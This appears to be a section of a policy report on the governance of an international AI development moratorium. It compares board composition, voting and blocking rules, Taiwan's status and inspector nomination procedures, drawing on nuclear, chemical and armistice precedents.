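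Russia sat on the OPCW Executive Council from the organisation's founding until 2023. That November, four Eastern European states stood for three seats, and Russia came last behind Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023). Russia lost again in 2024, to Czechia and North Macedonia, according to TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*. In 2025 the regional group could not agree on a list of candidates, so the plenary had to choose. Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine beat Armenia and Russia, according to the German mission's *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*. Russia received 51 votes that year and Slovakia 107, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*.

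Russia's fourth defeat came on 24 November 2026, when Poland won 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, published these figures and argued that a state which systematically breaks the chemical weapons ban cannot oversee it (Ukrinform, *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї*, 2026). Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the voting formula unfair because Russia and its supporters effectively had to vote for their opponents too, according to *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (Теляшев, 2026). He was right that states cast more than one vote each, since the votes total 274 and the convention has only 193 parties. But Russia would have lost without those extra votes. Even if all 46 of its supporters also voted for Estonia, Estonia would still have had 65 votes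 without theirs.

A moratorium board elected in this way could leave out the United States or China. That would keep a suspected violator from judging its own case, but it would also mean asking a great power to obey a body on which it has no vote. Russia has so far stayed in the chemical convention after losing its seat. Nobody knows whether a government that lost its seat on an AI board would also stay, with its leading companies under inspection and far more money at stake.

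The Montreal Protocol offers a third model in the committee that runs its Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of complying with the protocol. The committee has seven developing and seven developed countries, and each group picks its own members, under the terms of reference in *Annex V*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The plenary endorses the choice, and the Multilateral Fund describes the election as annual. If consensus fails, UNEP's published voting rule requires two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority within each group. UNEP's *Executive Committee* page explains that this prevents either donors or recipients from dominating, and the two groups take turns providing the chair.

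The committee is only a partial precedent, because it spends money and does not judge violations. Still, a moratorium also has two obvious groups of states, those that host the dangerous industry and those that would mainly suffer from its accidents. The treaty would have to define the line between them, perhaps by the number of AI chips on a state's territory. A state near that line would then have a reason to influence its count.

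### The IAEA formula applied to AI

If the drafters copied the IAEA formula and replaced "atomic energy" with "artificial intelligence", the outgoing board would need to name the ten states most advanced in AI, and the list would depend on what "advanced" meant. The table shows one plausible reading of three criteria. An informed reader could dispute several of the less clear cases.

| Criterion | Clear cases | Plausible choices for the remaining places |
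|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States, China | France, United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Israel, United Arab Emirates, India |
| Production of advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China, Japan | Ireland, Israel, Germany, Singapore, Malaysia |
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Germany, South Korea, China, Austria, Switzerland, United Kingdom, Israel |

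Only the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Israel are on all three lists. Taiwan leads in chip production but is not on the other two lists. The Netherlands qualifies only through ASML and its suppliers. France has a good claim if membership depends on models, but hardly any if it depends on factories. Britain's place on the first list is arguable because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

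Latin America, Africa and Eastern Europe have no state on any of the lists, so the rule about unrepresented areas would add Brazil, South Africa and probably Russia as the most advanced states in their areas. The number of designated seats would vary with the criterion, because each area missing from the top ten adds a seat.

The ISIA draft avoids these disputes by reserving its five designated seats for the permanent members of the Security Council. That gives seats to Russia, which is on none of the lists, and to France and Britain, which are well behind the leaders. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to compete with their neighbours for the ten elected seats. The practical argument for including the five is that any of them can veto enforcement at the Security Council, and each may cooperate more if it has taken part in the earlier decisions. But the permanent members were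 chosen in 1945, so the list is a poor guide to which states matter for AI.

A state's AI models seem the worst basis for giving it a seat. Model rankings can change within months, and much of the evidence is private, so Egypt's demand for proof would be hard to meet. Basing seats on models would also reward governments for building what the treaty forbids, and would give states that want a seat a strong incentive to build quickly before the treaty is signed. Factories are a better basis because they change slowly and are hard to hide. Governments and companies already publish figures on chip output and equipment sales, much like the data used by the chemical convention. Giving seats to suppliers also gives a vote to states that must bear much of the cost of the controls.

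However, supplier seats have a political drawback. Nine of the ten states on the equipment list are the United States or its allies and close partners, and the tenth is China. The chip list is a little more mixed because it includes Malaysia and Singapore. China would notice that even a formula naming no country could therefore give the United States a reliable majority among the designated members.

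Whatever criterion the drafters choose, they should let the board reapply it each year, as the IAEA does. Changing the number of seats is harder and could take a long time by the standards of AI. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the members adopted an amendment to make room for it among the most advanced states, but Mayhew records that the amendment took six years, until 1990, to enter into force.

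### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest case for any of these formulas. Its chip industry, led by TSMC, would earn it a seat, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would not accept it as one on the board. The same dispute arose in 1956, when the negotiators setting up the IAEA argued over which Chinese government to invite. In 1963 the government in Taipei won a Far East seat on the agency's Board as "China". It lost its place in the agency in 1971, when the members recognised Beijing instead.

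Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan accept inspections under a special arrangement, modeled on the one for its nuclear inspections. Their draft needs this arrangement more than they acknowledge, because Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and the factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Read literally, it would forbid Taiwan from running the plants that the world's chip supply depends on. Their council may invite additional states to its discussions only if they are parties, so Taiwan could not attend even as a guest.

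An inspection agreement alone would also give Taiwan no say in decisions about its main industry, while China held a veto over them. Under the nuclear arrangement, Taiwan gave up a weapons programme but kept its power stations. This bargain would be worse, because the council could cap the output of Taiwan's most valuable factories. Taiwanese officials might reasonably want something in return for agreeing.

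Other organisations have found ways to include Taiwan without calling it a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory. In the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific, it takes part in decisions as a "fishing entity", a category negotiators invented largely for this purpose. An AI treaty could create a category of "chip-producing entity", with a duty to accept inspection and a right to speak, and perhaps vote, on production limits. Beijing agreed to the earlier arrangements because it wanted the trade deal and access to the fishery. It might agree again if the alternative were a moratorium that left the largest chip factories unsupervised, though it would probably resist giving Taiwan a vote on anything that looked like security policy.

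If Taiwan cannot have a vote, it could have the status that Ghana and Tunisia had in 1962, with a right to sit and speak but not to vote. Ghana and Tunisia found that unsatisfactory, even though they could expect full seats later. But it would let Taiwanese engineers take part in the board's discussions of what can and cannot be hidden in a factory.

### How many members can stop a decision?

A blocking coalition is the smallest group of members able to stop a decision under a given voting rule. If v members vote and a proposal needs p votes to pass, the coalition has v − p + 1 members. On a board of 15 where all members vote and a proposal needs eight votes, the coalition has 15 − 8 + 1 = 8 members. If the board can make decisions with few members present, the smallest number of votes that can pass a proposal also matters.

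| Board and rule | Seats | Votes to pass if all vote | Blocking coalition if all vote | Fewest votes that can pass a decision, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition draft, consensus | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ISIA draft, majority | 15 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| IAEA, majority | 35 | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| IAEA, two-thirds (budget) | 35 | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| OPCW, two-thirds of all members | 41 | 28 | 14 | 28 |
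| Multilateral Fund committee | 14 | 10, with at least 4 from each group | 4 from one group, or any 5 | Depends on attendance |

The ISIA draft on If Anyone Builds It sets a quorum of two-thirds, or ten of the 15 members. If exactly ten attend and none abstains, six members, or 40 per cent of the board, can pass a decision. The five permanent members of the Security Council cannot prevent this by walking out, because the ten elected members would still make a quorum. Six of those ten could then lower the training threshold for the United States and China in their absence.

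Such a vote would be legal but probably useless, since the two governments would ignore it. Any six members can also stop all business, including urgent proposals, by staying away, because the remaining nine are too few for a quorum. In practice, the blocking coalition on the ISIA board is therefore six members rather than eight, provided the six are willing to boycott the meeting.

The IAEA's rules have the same weakness on a larger scale. Its Board has a quorum of 24 out of 35, so any 12 absentees can halt it, and the 13 designated states could do so together. The OPCW avoids the problem by requiring yes votes from two-thirds of all Council members, not just those present, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. But this means 28 governments must actively support every substantive decision, and a delegation without instructions from its capital counts against. For an AI board, a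 requirement based on all members seems right for changing limits but too slow for urgent, routine business.

This arithmetic also explains Tarabrin's complaint that one bloc now holds more than a third of the OPCW's Council. The Western and Eastern European groups together have 15 seats, or 37 per cent, and it takes 14 to block a decision of substance. If he meant those 15, and if they always vote together, they can block any such decision. But they could have done so even with Russia in one of the seats, because the other 14 would have been enough. Without a seat, Russia has no vote and no place in the discussions, but its absence did not give the others the power to block. To pass a decision of substance, the 15 would still need 13 more votes.

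The coalition draft differs sharply from the rest. Scher and colleagues write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no board, and they mean the IAEA's. Both bodies supervise the technical staff and choose a director-general, although the IAEA's plenary must approve its Board's choice. Their voting rules differ, however. No member of the IAEA's Board has a veto, and when all 35 members vote, it takes 18 to defeat an ordinary proposal. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to three, with China and Russia against. Under the coalition draft's rule, either of them could have blocked that finding. The proposed council is more like a UN Security Council with two permanent members instead of five and no elected ones.

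### Why great powers want a veto

In the Baruch Plan for nuclear control, the United States proposed to do without vetoes. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. He said that punishment for violators must be certain and that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The reasoning is hard to fault, because a treaty can't restrain a state that is willing to break it and able to veto its own punishment.

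Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a different treaty. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks, which only the United States had, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their vetoes. The Soviet position was partly self-serving, since Moscow was building its own bomb, but the Soviet Union could also be easily outvoted. The Security Council then had 11 members and needed seven votes to pass a decision, so blocking one took five votes. The Soviet Union could count on only two, its own and Poland's. Without a veto, it would have put its nuclear industry, and possibly its territory, at the mercy of a majority that usually voted with Washington.

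Some Americans also thought Baruch was wrong to make the veto his main fight. Dean Acheson, who had supervised the report on which the plan drew, believed that automatic punishment added little, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto need not apply to the daily work of inspectors. This was a significant concession, but it left enforcement under the veto, and the two sides never agreed on what the inspectors could see. The commission adopted the American proposals at the end of the month by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It then spent years in what Mayhew calls near fruitless debate about access and measurements, and the UN dissolved it in 1952.

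The Soviet Union nevertheless joined the IAEA five years later, although it had no veto there and only two allies on the 23-member Board. In 1961 its delegation was still complaining of an "automatic voting majority" for the West, and proposed giving a third of the seats each to socialist, capitalist and neutral countries so that the Board would reflect the world as it was. But the Soviet Union stayed, probably because the agency had no right to inspect Soviet weapons plants, and a great power can tolerate losing votes about other countries' reactors.

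That makes the IAEA a weak precedent for a moratorium without vetoes, because the sites that matter most would be American and Chinese. The OPCW is a better precedent, because the United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons, both accepted inspections under a Council on which neither had a veto. They could do so partly because the Council cannot punish anyone itself. Under *Article VIII*, it can ask a party to put matters right, make recommendations to the plenary, and take grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

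Great powers will therefore accept being outvoted more readily on facts than on consequences. An AI board could decide by majority whether a data centre has broken the limit, as long as members know that the finding does not by itself authorise sanctions or force. This is less than Baruch wanted, but a public finding against the United States or China would still have some value because other governments could respond to it individually. No single member could block the finding, whereas the coalition draft would let the accused state do so.

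### A small council or a wide one?

The best reason for a two-power council is that the United States and China can start without anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A council of two would also have to decide by consensus, so neither government could recruit a majority against the other. Despite its drawbacks, consensus is useful when both powers are armed and suspicious, because neither would sign a treaty that let the other's allies shut down its data centres.

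By their estimate, a third country could have a system as capable as those the two powers had stopped building after two years, so the arrangement would need other members before then. That country might regard the two powers' restraint as an opportunity, and other states control some of the means of preventing this. The United States and China could press the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking equipment and South Korea to withhold memory chips, but the Dutch and South Koreans would do so more reliably if they sat on the board. Belgium's argument about uranium producers applies to them with little change.

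Wide membership also makes findings more believable. If an American and a Chinese official agree that a data centre in India has broken the rules, the Indian government can say that two rivals have combined to hold it back. A vote that includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would be harder to dismiss. Denmark objected in 1956 to dividing nations into groups of unequal status, and a two-member council would be the most extreme division of that kind in any arms control body with global reach. Governments outside the council might comply for a while under pressure, but they would have little reason to report suspicions about a neighbour or spend money on finding hidden chips.

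A large board can still be unfair, however. A board of 35 would include many governments with no AI industry and few experts, and some would trade their votes for help on other matters. One vote per state also gives rich countries a reason to recruit friendly states, as both sides did in the whaling commission. A large board is also slow to agree on anything that embarrasses a powerful member, even if no member has a veto.

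A middle course would give each great power enough protection to join without letting it block every decision alone. The Soviet idea of thirds could be adapted into a board of 15, with five states close to the United States, five close to China and five in neither camp. If decisions needed only a simple majority of eight, either camp could join with the neutral states and outvote the other. If they needed 11 votes, any five states could block them, so each camp would be safe as long as it voted together. To block a decision, either power would have to persuade friendly states, which is harder than casting a veto alone. It would be difficult to decide which camp some states belong to, and India or Saudi Arabia might refuse to say.

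The Multilateral Fund's split is simpler to write down but would favour the United States. If the seven industrial seats went to the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, the United States would need only three allies to block a decision within that group. China would find no allies there, so it would need four votes among the developing countries or five across the whole board. Negotiators for both powers would certainly do this calculation for each criterion before accepting any formula.

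The case for a small council is stronger for the first year or two, because nothing else is likely to be ready in time. After that, the case for a wider council grows as more countries become able to build what the treaty forbids. But a council that has to approve its own enlargement may never enlarge. No state has a veto on the IAEA's Board, yet an amendment to expand the Board from 35 seats to 43, which members adopted in 1999, had still not entered into force in 2026, because two-thirds of all members have to ratify it. A treaty that begins with two powers should therefore set when other states will join the council, and how many, before the first two have anything to lose by it.

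## How should the parties nominate the people who inspect and assess?

The parties should choose inspectors and assessors as individuals, through a procedure separate from the one that allocates board seats. Board members represent their states, so Brazil can replace its delegate at any time and expect the new one to follow its instructions. An inspector's report, however, is useful only if the inspector would apply the same standards to any country's data centre. A separate procedure also lets the parties choose inspectors from countries without a board seat, which may well have the best candidates.

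A nomination procedure has to settle who proposes a name and who can reject it. The parties can use any of five methods that governments have tried: sending their own officials, asking neutral countries to send theirs, letting the inspected state refuse names, hiring an independent staff, or taking applications from anyone.

### Officials of the parties

The simplest method is for each side to name its own people and accept the other side's. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials watched the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet officials watched the gate of an American plant in Utah. The officials did not have to be neutral, because each side had its own.

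The coalition draft extends this method to training, where American and Chinese inspectors must approve any run above 10²² FLOP. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they can demand changes but may not take away data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues set no deadline for the inspectors' decision, require no reasons for a refusal and provide no appeal. Washington and Beijing each choose their own inspector, and the host country has no right to object to either choice.

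This could work between the two powers, since a Chinese inspector who blocked an American run without good cause could expect an American inspector to do the same in China. A South Korean company would have no such protection. It would have to open its code to officials from two countries with rival companies, and neither official would risk anything by refusing approval. An honest inspector would also be in a difficult position, because a government employee can't easily ignore an instruction to refuse.

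Nobody can reject the representatives whom the parties send to the draft's research division either, and the text doesn't require them to have any qualifications. The division has to decide, for example, whether a proposed study of more efficient training is prohibited or only monitored. If a hundred states joined, a hundred representatives, many of them diplomats, could take part in that decision, and they would probably bargain over the boundary, which is a poor way to judge a technical question.

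### Neutral countries

In Korea, neither side would let the other's officials inspect its ports. The armistice of July 1953 allowed both sides to replace troops and weapons one for one but not to add to them, and it assigned a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its forces had not fought in Korea. The communist side had first proposed the Soviet Union as well, but the UN Command refused, and the negotiators agreed to drop both the Soviet Union and Norway, which the UN Command had proposed. Each side could thus reject a nominee it found unacceptable, but it still had to accept its enemy's allies.

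The commission had four members and no casting vote. Its inspection teams drew equally on Sweden and Switzerland on one side and Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other, so they could deadlock too. When the UN Command complained that North Korea had brought in combat aircraft, the Swedish and Swiss members could not get Polish and Czechoslovak agreement to an effective investigation. South Korea, whose busy ports were much easier to watch than the North's, regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak officers as spies. In June 1956 the UN Command ended inspections in the South. A year later it renounced the ban on new types of weapon, and in early 1958 the United States moved nuclear weapons into South Korea. Small Swedish and Swiss delegations remain beside the demarcation line, but they have not inspected ports since the 1950s.

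In 1954, the Geneva conference on Indochina avoided tied votes on the commission for Vietnam by appointing three countries, Canada and Poland from opposing sides and India as chair. The commission could decide most questions by majority, but the most serious ones, which might restart the war, required unanimity. If the members could not agree on those, they would send majority and minority reports to the governments that had taken part in the conference.

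This commission did produce findings. In June 1962 India and Canada reported, over Polish dissent, that North Vietnam was sending men and arms into the South. The same report found that South Vietnam's military ties with the United States also broke the agreement. In 1965 India and Poland drew attention to American bombing of the North, and Canada dissented. India held the deciding vote, so its relations with the Soviet Union, China and the United States could affect any finding. The war continued, though the nomination procedure can hardly be blamed for that. The members did not stay neutral either. In 1964 the Canadian commissioner, Blair Seaborn, carried private warnings from the United States to North Vietnam.

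Neutral countries would be harder to find for AI. Countries with enough expertise to inspect a large data centre mostly depend on American chips, Chinese customers or both. If Washington nominated Japan and the Netherlands, and Beijing nominated Pakistan and Belarus, the result would look much like the commission in Korea.

International arbitration can avoid a tie between the two sides' appointees by adding members whom neither side appoints alone. The United States and Iran set up a tribunal in 1981 to settle claims between them. Each government appoints three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority chooses. The tribunal has resolved thousands of claims, even though the two governments have had no diplomatic relations throughout its existence. The parties to a moratorium could use the same method if they agreed on the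 appointing authority before any dispute arose.

### Inspectors whom a state may refuse

The IAEA proposes its own inspectors, but the inspected state has to accept them. Under the agency's standard agreement, the director-general sends the government each inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to answer. If it refuses, the agency proposes someone else. A government can withdraw its acceptance later. The director-general can take the matter to the Board only if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections. Under an additional protocol that the Board approved in 1997, an inspector can work in a country unless its government objects within three months.

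Iran has shown how a state can weaken inspections without stopping them. In January 2007 it barred 38 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more, who the director-general said made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. The IAEA could send replacements, but they would not know the sites as well. A government that wants to hide something therefore has little need to refuse all inspectors if it can remove the most experienced ones.

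For challenge inspections, the coalition draft requires even more consent. Both the party that requested the inspection and the party under suspicion must approve the team, using lists that the secretariat maintains. The requester's approval stops the suspect from filling the team with friends. However, Scher and colleagues set no minimum length for the lists and do not provide for a party that approves nobody. The suspect must open the site within 24 hours, but it could still keep inspectors out by approving none of them.

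The Chemical Weapons Convention mostly prevents states from obstructing an inspection by rejecting the inspectors. Its secretariat sends every party the names of its inspectors, and a party that does not object in writing within 30 days has accepted them. Once the secretariat has announced an inspection, the state can't remove anyone from the team. An early objection does less damage than a late one, because the government has to guess which inspectors will be sent. The convention does not limit how many names a state may reject, though, and an AI treaty probably should.

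### International civil servants

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its specialists and generally kept paying their salaries. Within weeks, the commission had people who knew such weapons at first hand. These specialists supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

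But the specialists still worked for the governments that had lent them. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications for its own purposes. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, usually when it wanted to keep them out of a building, and it appeared to have been partly right. The inspectors had left Iraq the month before, and UNSCOM never returned.

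In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, and required its staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. The UN hired, trained and paid them, using revenue from Iraqi oil. Governments still had a say in who led the commission, but not in the choice of each inspector. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, first proposed Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM for its first six years. Russia and China were among those who objected, and the Council settled on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them his inspectors' findings in return.

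Some former UNSCOM inspectors thought the new commission had given up too much expertise. In the winter of 2002–03 it carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. American-led teams that searched Iraq after the invasion found none either. This is good evidence of the staff's independence, since they had been under great pressure to find something. It is weaker evidence of their skill, because Iraq had so little left to hide.

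Both of MIRI's drafts provide for a permanent secretariat, which could recruit its inspectors on UNMOVIC's terms. Under the coalition draft, however, this would not avoid UNSCOM's problem, because the United States and China see everything the secretariat receives. An Indian company would have to assume that whatever it showed even the most independent inspector could reach two foreign intelligence services. A narrower rule could give the two powers the measurements behind each finding, such as chip counts and electricity records, but keep a company's code and data inside the secretariat. The two powers would trust the findings somewhat less, but other countries would have less reason to obstruct inspections.

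An international civil service also has weaknesses. Recruitment is slow, governments lobby for posts for their nationals, and UN salaries are far below what AI companies pay. The IAEA and the OPCW also normally limit professional staff to about seven years of service. This brings in people with recent experience, but it means many inspectors are thinking about their next employer, which may be their own government or a company they have inspected.

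### An open call

The United Nations has already used an open call to choose AI experts for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research but does not carry out inspections, and its remit excludes military AI. Even so, the selection of its members is the best available test of whether governments can agree on a list of AI experts.

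The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants for the unpaid post to complete a form and send a CV of at most three pages, in English. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had independently reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended 40 people, so about one in 65 applicants succeeded. He had to consider expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' own nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

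The General Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel and the associated dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Choosing different experts would not have met this objection, because it was to the panel's existence.

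Ukraine, which abstained, did object to an individual expert. Its delegate said that Russia's nominee helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, a potential conflict of interest. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists one Russian, Andrei Neznamov, who is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine could not vote against him alone, because the Assembly was voting on all 40 experts together. Voting on the whole list protects experts whom a powerful state dislikes, but it also protects any expert with a real conflict of interest. Such a conflict may be tolerable on a panel of 40 that writes summaries, but it would not be on an inspection team of five.

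The limit of two members per nationality is also weaker than it appears, because the rules don't limit how many members work in one country or industry. Besides its two American members, the panel includes an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and a Senegalese and a Latvian at Princeton. Four others work for large American technology companies: an Ethiopian at Microsoft, a Frenchwoman at Google DeepMind, a German at Meta and an Italian at Salesforce. None of this is improper, and the limit on affiliations prevents any one company from taking a third seat, but an employer can put more pressure on most people than the country that issued their passport.

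In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, recalls that they wanted a larger role in nominating experts to the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke doubts that it can be, because they employ four of its members. He adds that governments were unwilling to leave the job of supporting the panel to the UN's digital technologies office. That office still helped review the candidates, and its head coordinates the panel's secretariat. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

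For a moratorium, an open call seems better suited to the scientific panel that advises on limits than to the inspectorate. It brings in people no government would have thought of. But an unpaid, part-time post suits professors and people whose companies give them the time, while inspecting data centres is a full-time job that has to be paid.

### Experts without ties to AI companies

Whichever method the parties choose, many of the people who best understand large training runs work for the companies that would have to stop them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so many people can read a technical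 paper, but few have run a very large training job and know how someone might disguise one.

Most inspection work does not need AI expertise. Counting chips, checking seals and comparing electricity records with a declaration are jobs for electrical engineers and data-centre technicians. American nuclear regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. At the same ratio, 400 declared data centres would need 800 inspectors. Only a small part of that staff would have to judge whether training code contained a forbidden technique.

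The moratorium would also put some of the experts out of work. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to employ former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. An AI inspectorate could similarly hire its inspectors from the companies. Recruiting 200 people would take four per cent of the 5,000. These recruits would know how companies could evade inspection, but many would own shares in their old employers, which would probably rise if the moratorium ended.

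*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) was the strictest proposal for the UN panel. It would have barred from the main expert committee anyone whom a government or company currently employs or pays significant consulting fees. Former employees could have served. Each working group of 15 to 20 members could have included up to three experts with industry ties, and companies would otherwise have contributed through a separate advisory council. Guterres's office would have drawn up the list of candidates, and a council of 40 states would have approved it.

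Judging by the UN's short published descriptions, this rule would have excluded at least eight of the panel's 40 members. They include the four at American technology companies, Neznamov, two who help run smaller companies and a research director at Australia's national science agency. The last case suggests the rule is too broad for a moratorium, since public laboratories have no shares to protect and employ many of the people who understand the hardware. But the exemption for former employees is too generous without a rule on shareholdings. Before starting work, an inspector should have to sell any shares in AI and chip companies or put them in a trust that someone else controls.

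The UN adopted a milder rule based on disclosure. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final resolution requires them to disclose all conflicts when they apply and throughout their term, though it no longer mentions potential or perceived ones. It does not specify who must read the disclosures or what should happen as a result.

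That omission soon caused trouble. After the panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after his investigation found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN would have done better to publish those ties itself, however significant they were.

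Tucker and colleagues describe more developed rules on conflicts of interest at three other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues recommend published declarations, a standing committee, and recusal rules under which a member with a conflict steps aside from the decision it affects. Of these, a moratorium most needs the committee, because with disclosure alone each government could decide for itself that its rival's experts are compromised.

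Nominees may have a personal as well as a financial interest in the moratorium. Someone who has campaigned for a halt may be reluctant to report that it is no longer needed, and an inspector's salary depends on the halt continuing. Tucker and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem in the panel's report, whose emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. A rule that excluded everyone with an opinion about AI would also exclude everyone who knows the subject, so the parties would do better to mix opinions within a team and publish any dissent.

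Independent assessors can still depend on evidence from the companies they assess. The panel warned that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it relied heavily on developers' figures when it described what those systems can do. An inspectorate that used a company's own meter to check its electricity use would make the same mistake.

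### A nomination procedure for a small team

The parties can combine the safest parts of these methods. Suppose the United States suspects a data centre in China, and the board has approved an inspection. The treaty provides for a team of five, with two hardware engineers, one specialist in power and networks and two people who can read training code.

To prepare for this, the secretariat would publish a roster each year of 60 employees it has recruited by open call, 20 in each of the three specialities. Within a speciality, no more than two people could have ties to the same country through nationality or their last employer. Every party would then have 30 days to strike up to four names in each speciality, without giving reasons. The limit has to apply to each speciality separately because a party that could strike any 12 names might remove 12 of the 20 code readers, and two parties acting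 together could remove them all.

| Step | Who acts | What the United States can block | What China can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the roster and declarations of interest | Secretariat | Nothing | Nothing |
| Annual objections, within 30 days | Every party | Four names in each speciality | Four names in each speciality |
| Further objections, for a proven conflict of interest | Standing conflicts committee | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself |
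| Drawing the team by lot | Director-general | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reporting by majority, with any dissent attached | The five inspectors | Nothing | Nothing |

In the worst case, the United States and China strike different names, which removes eight of the 20 people in each speciality. The secretariat also excludes anyone with ties to either country, up to four more. That leaves at least eight people in each speciality, or 24 in all, minus any the conflicts committee removes. The director-general draws the five by lot from this group, and neither government can object afterwards. The coalition draft would need an amendment to allow this, since a veto over the result would defeat the purpose of the lottery.

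The draw also makes it harder to corrupt a team. Suppose a government had secretly recruited two of the eight available people in each speciality. Its recruits would form a majority of the five-person team in only about 9 per cent of draws. The draw protects secrets much less well, since the team would include at least one recruit about 78 per cent of the time. The inspected country could therefore accept the team's verdict and still have good reason to restrict what each inspector sees. For example, it might let only the two code readers see the code, and only on a machine that stays in the building.

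## Can the board change the limits without a new treaty?

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed training threshold loses its force. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a given model has historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, if the limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model one year after signature that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty was signed. After five years, the developer could train one that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

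Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take a hundredth of that in a little over four years. A moratorium that began now with a limit fixed at that lower level would therefore let developers match most of those models by early 2031 without breaking any rule.

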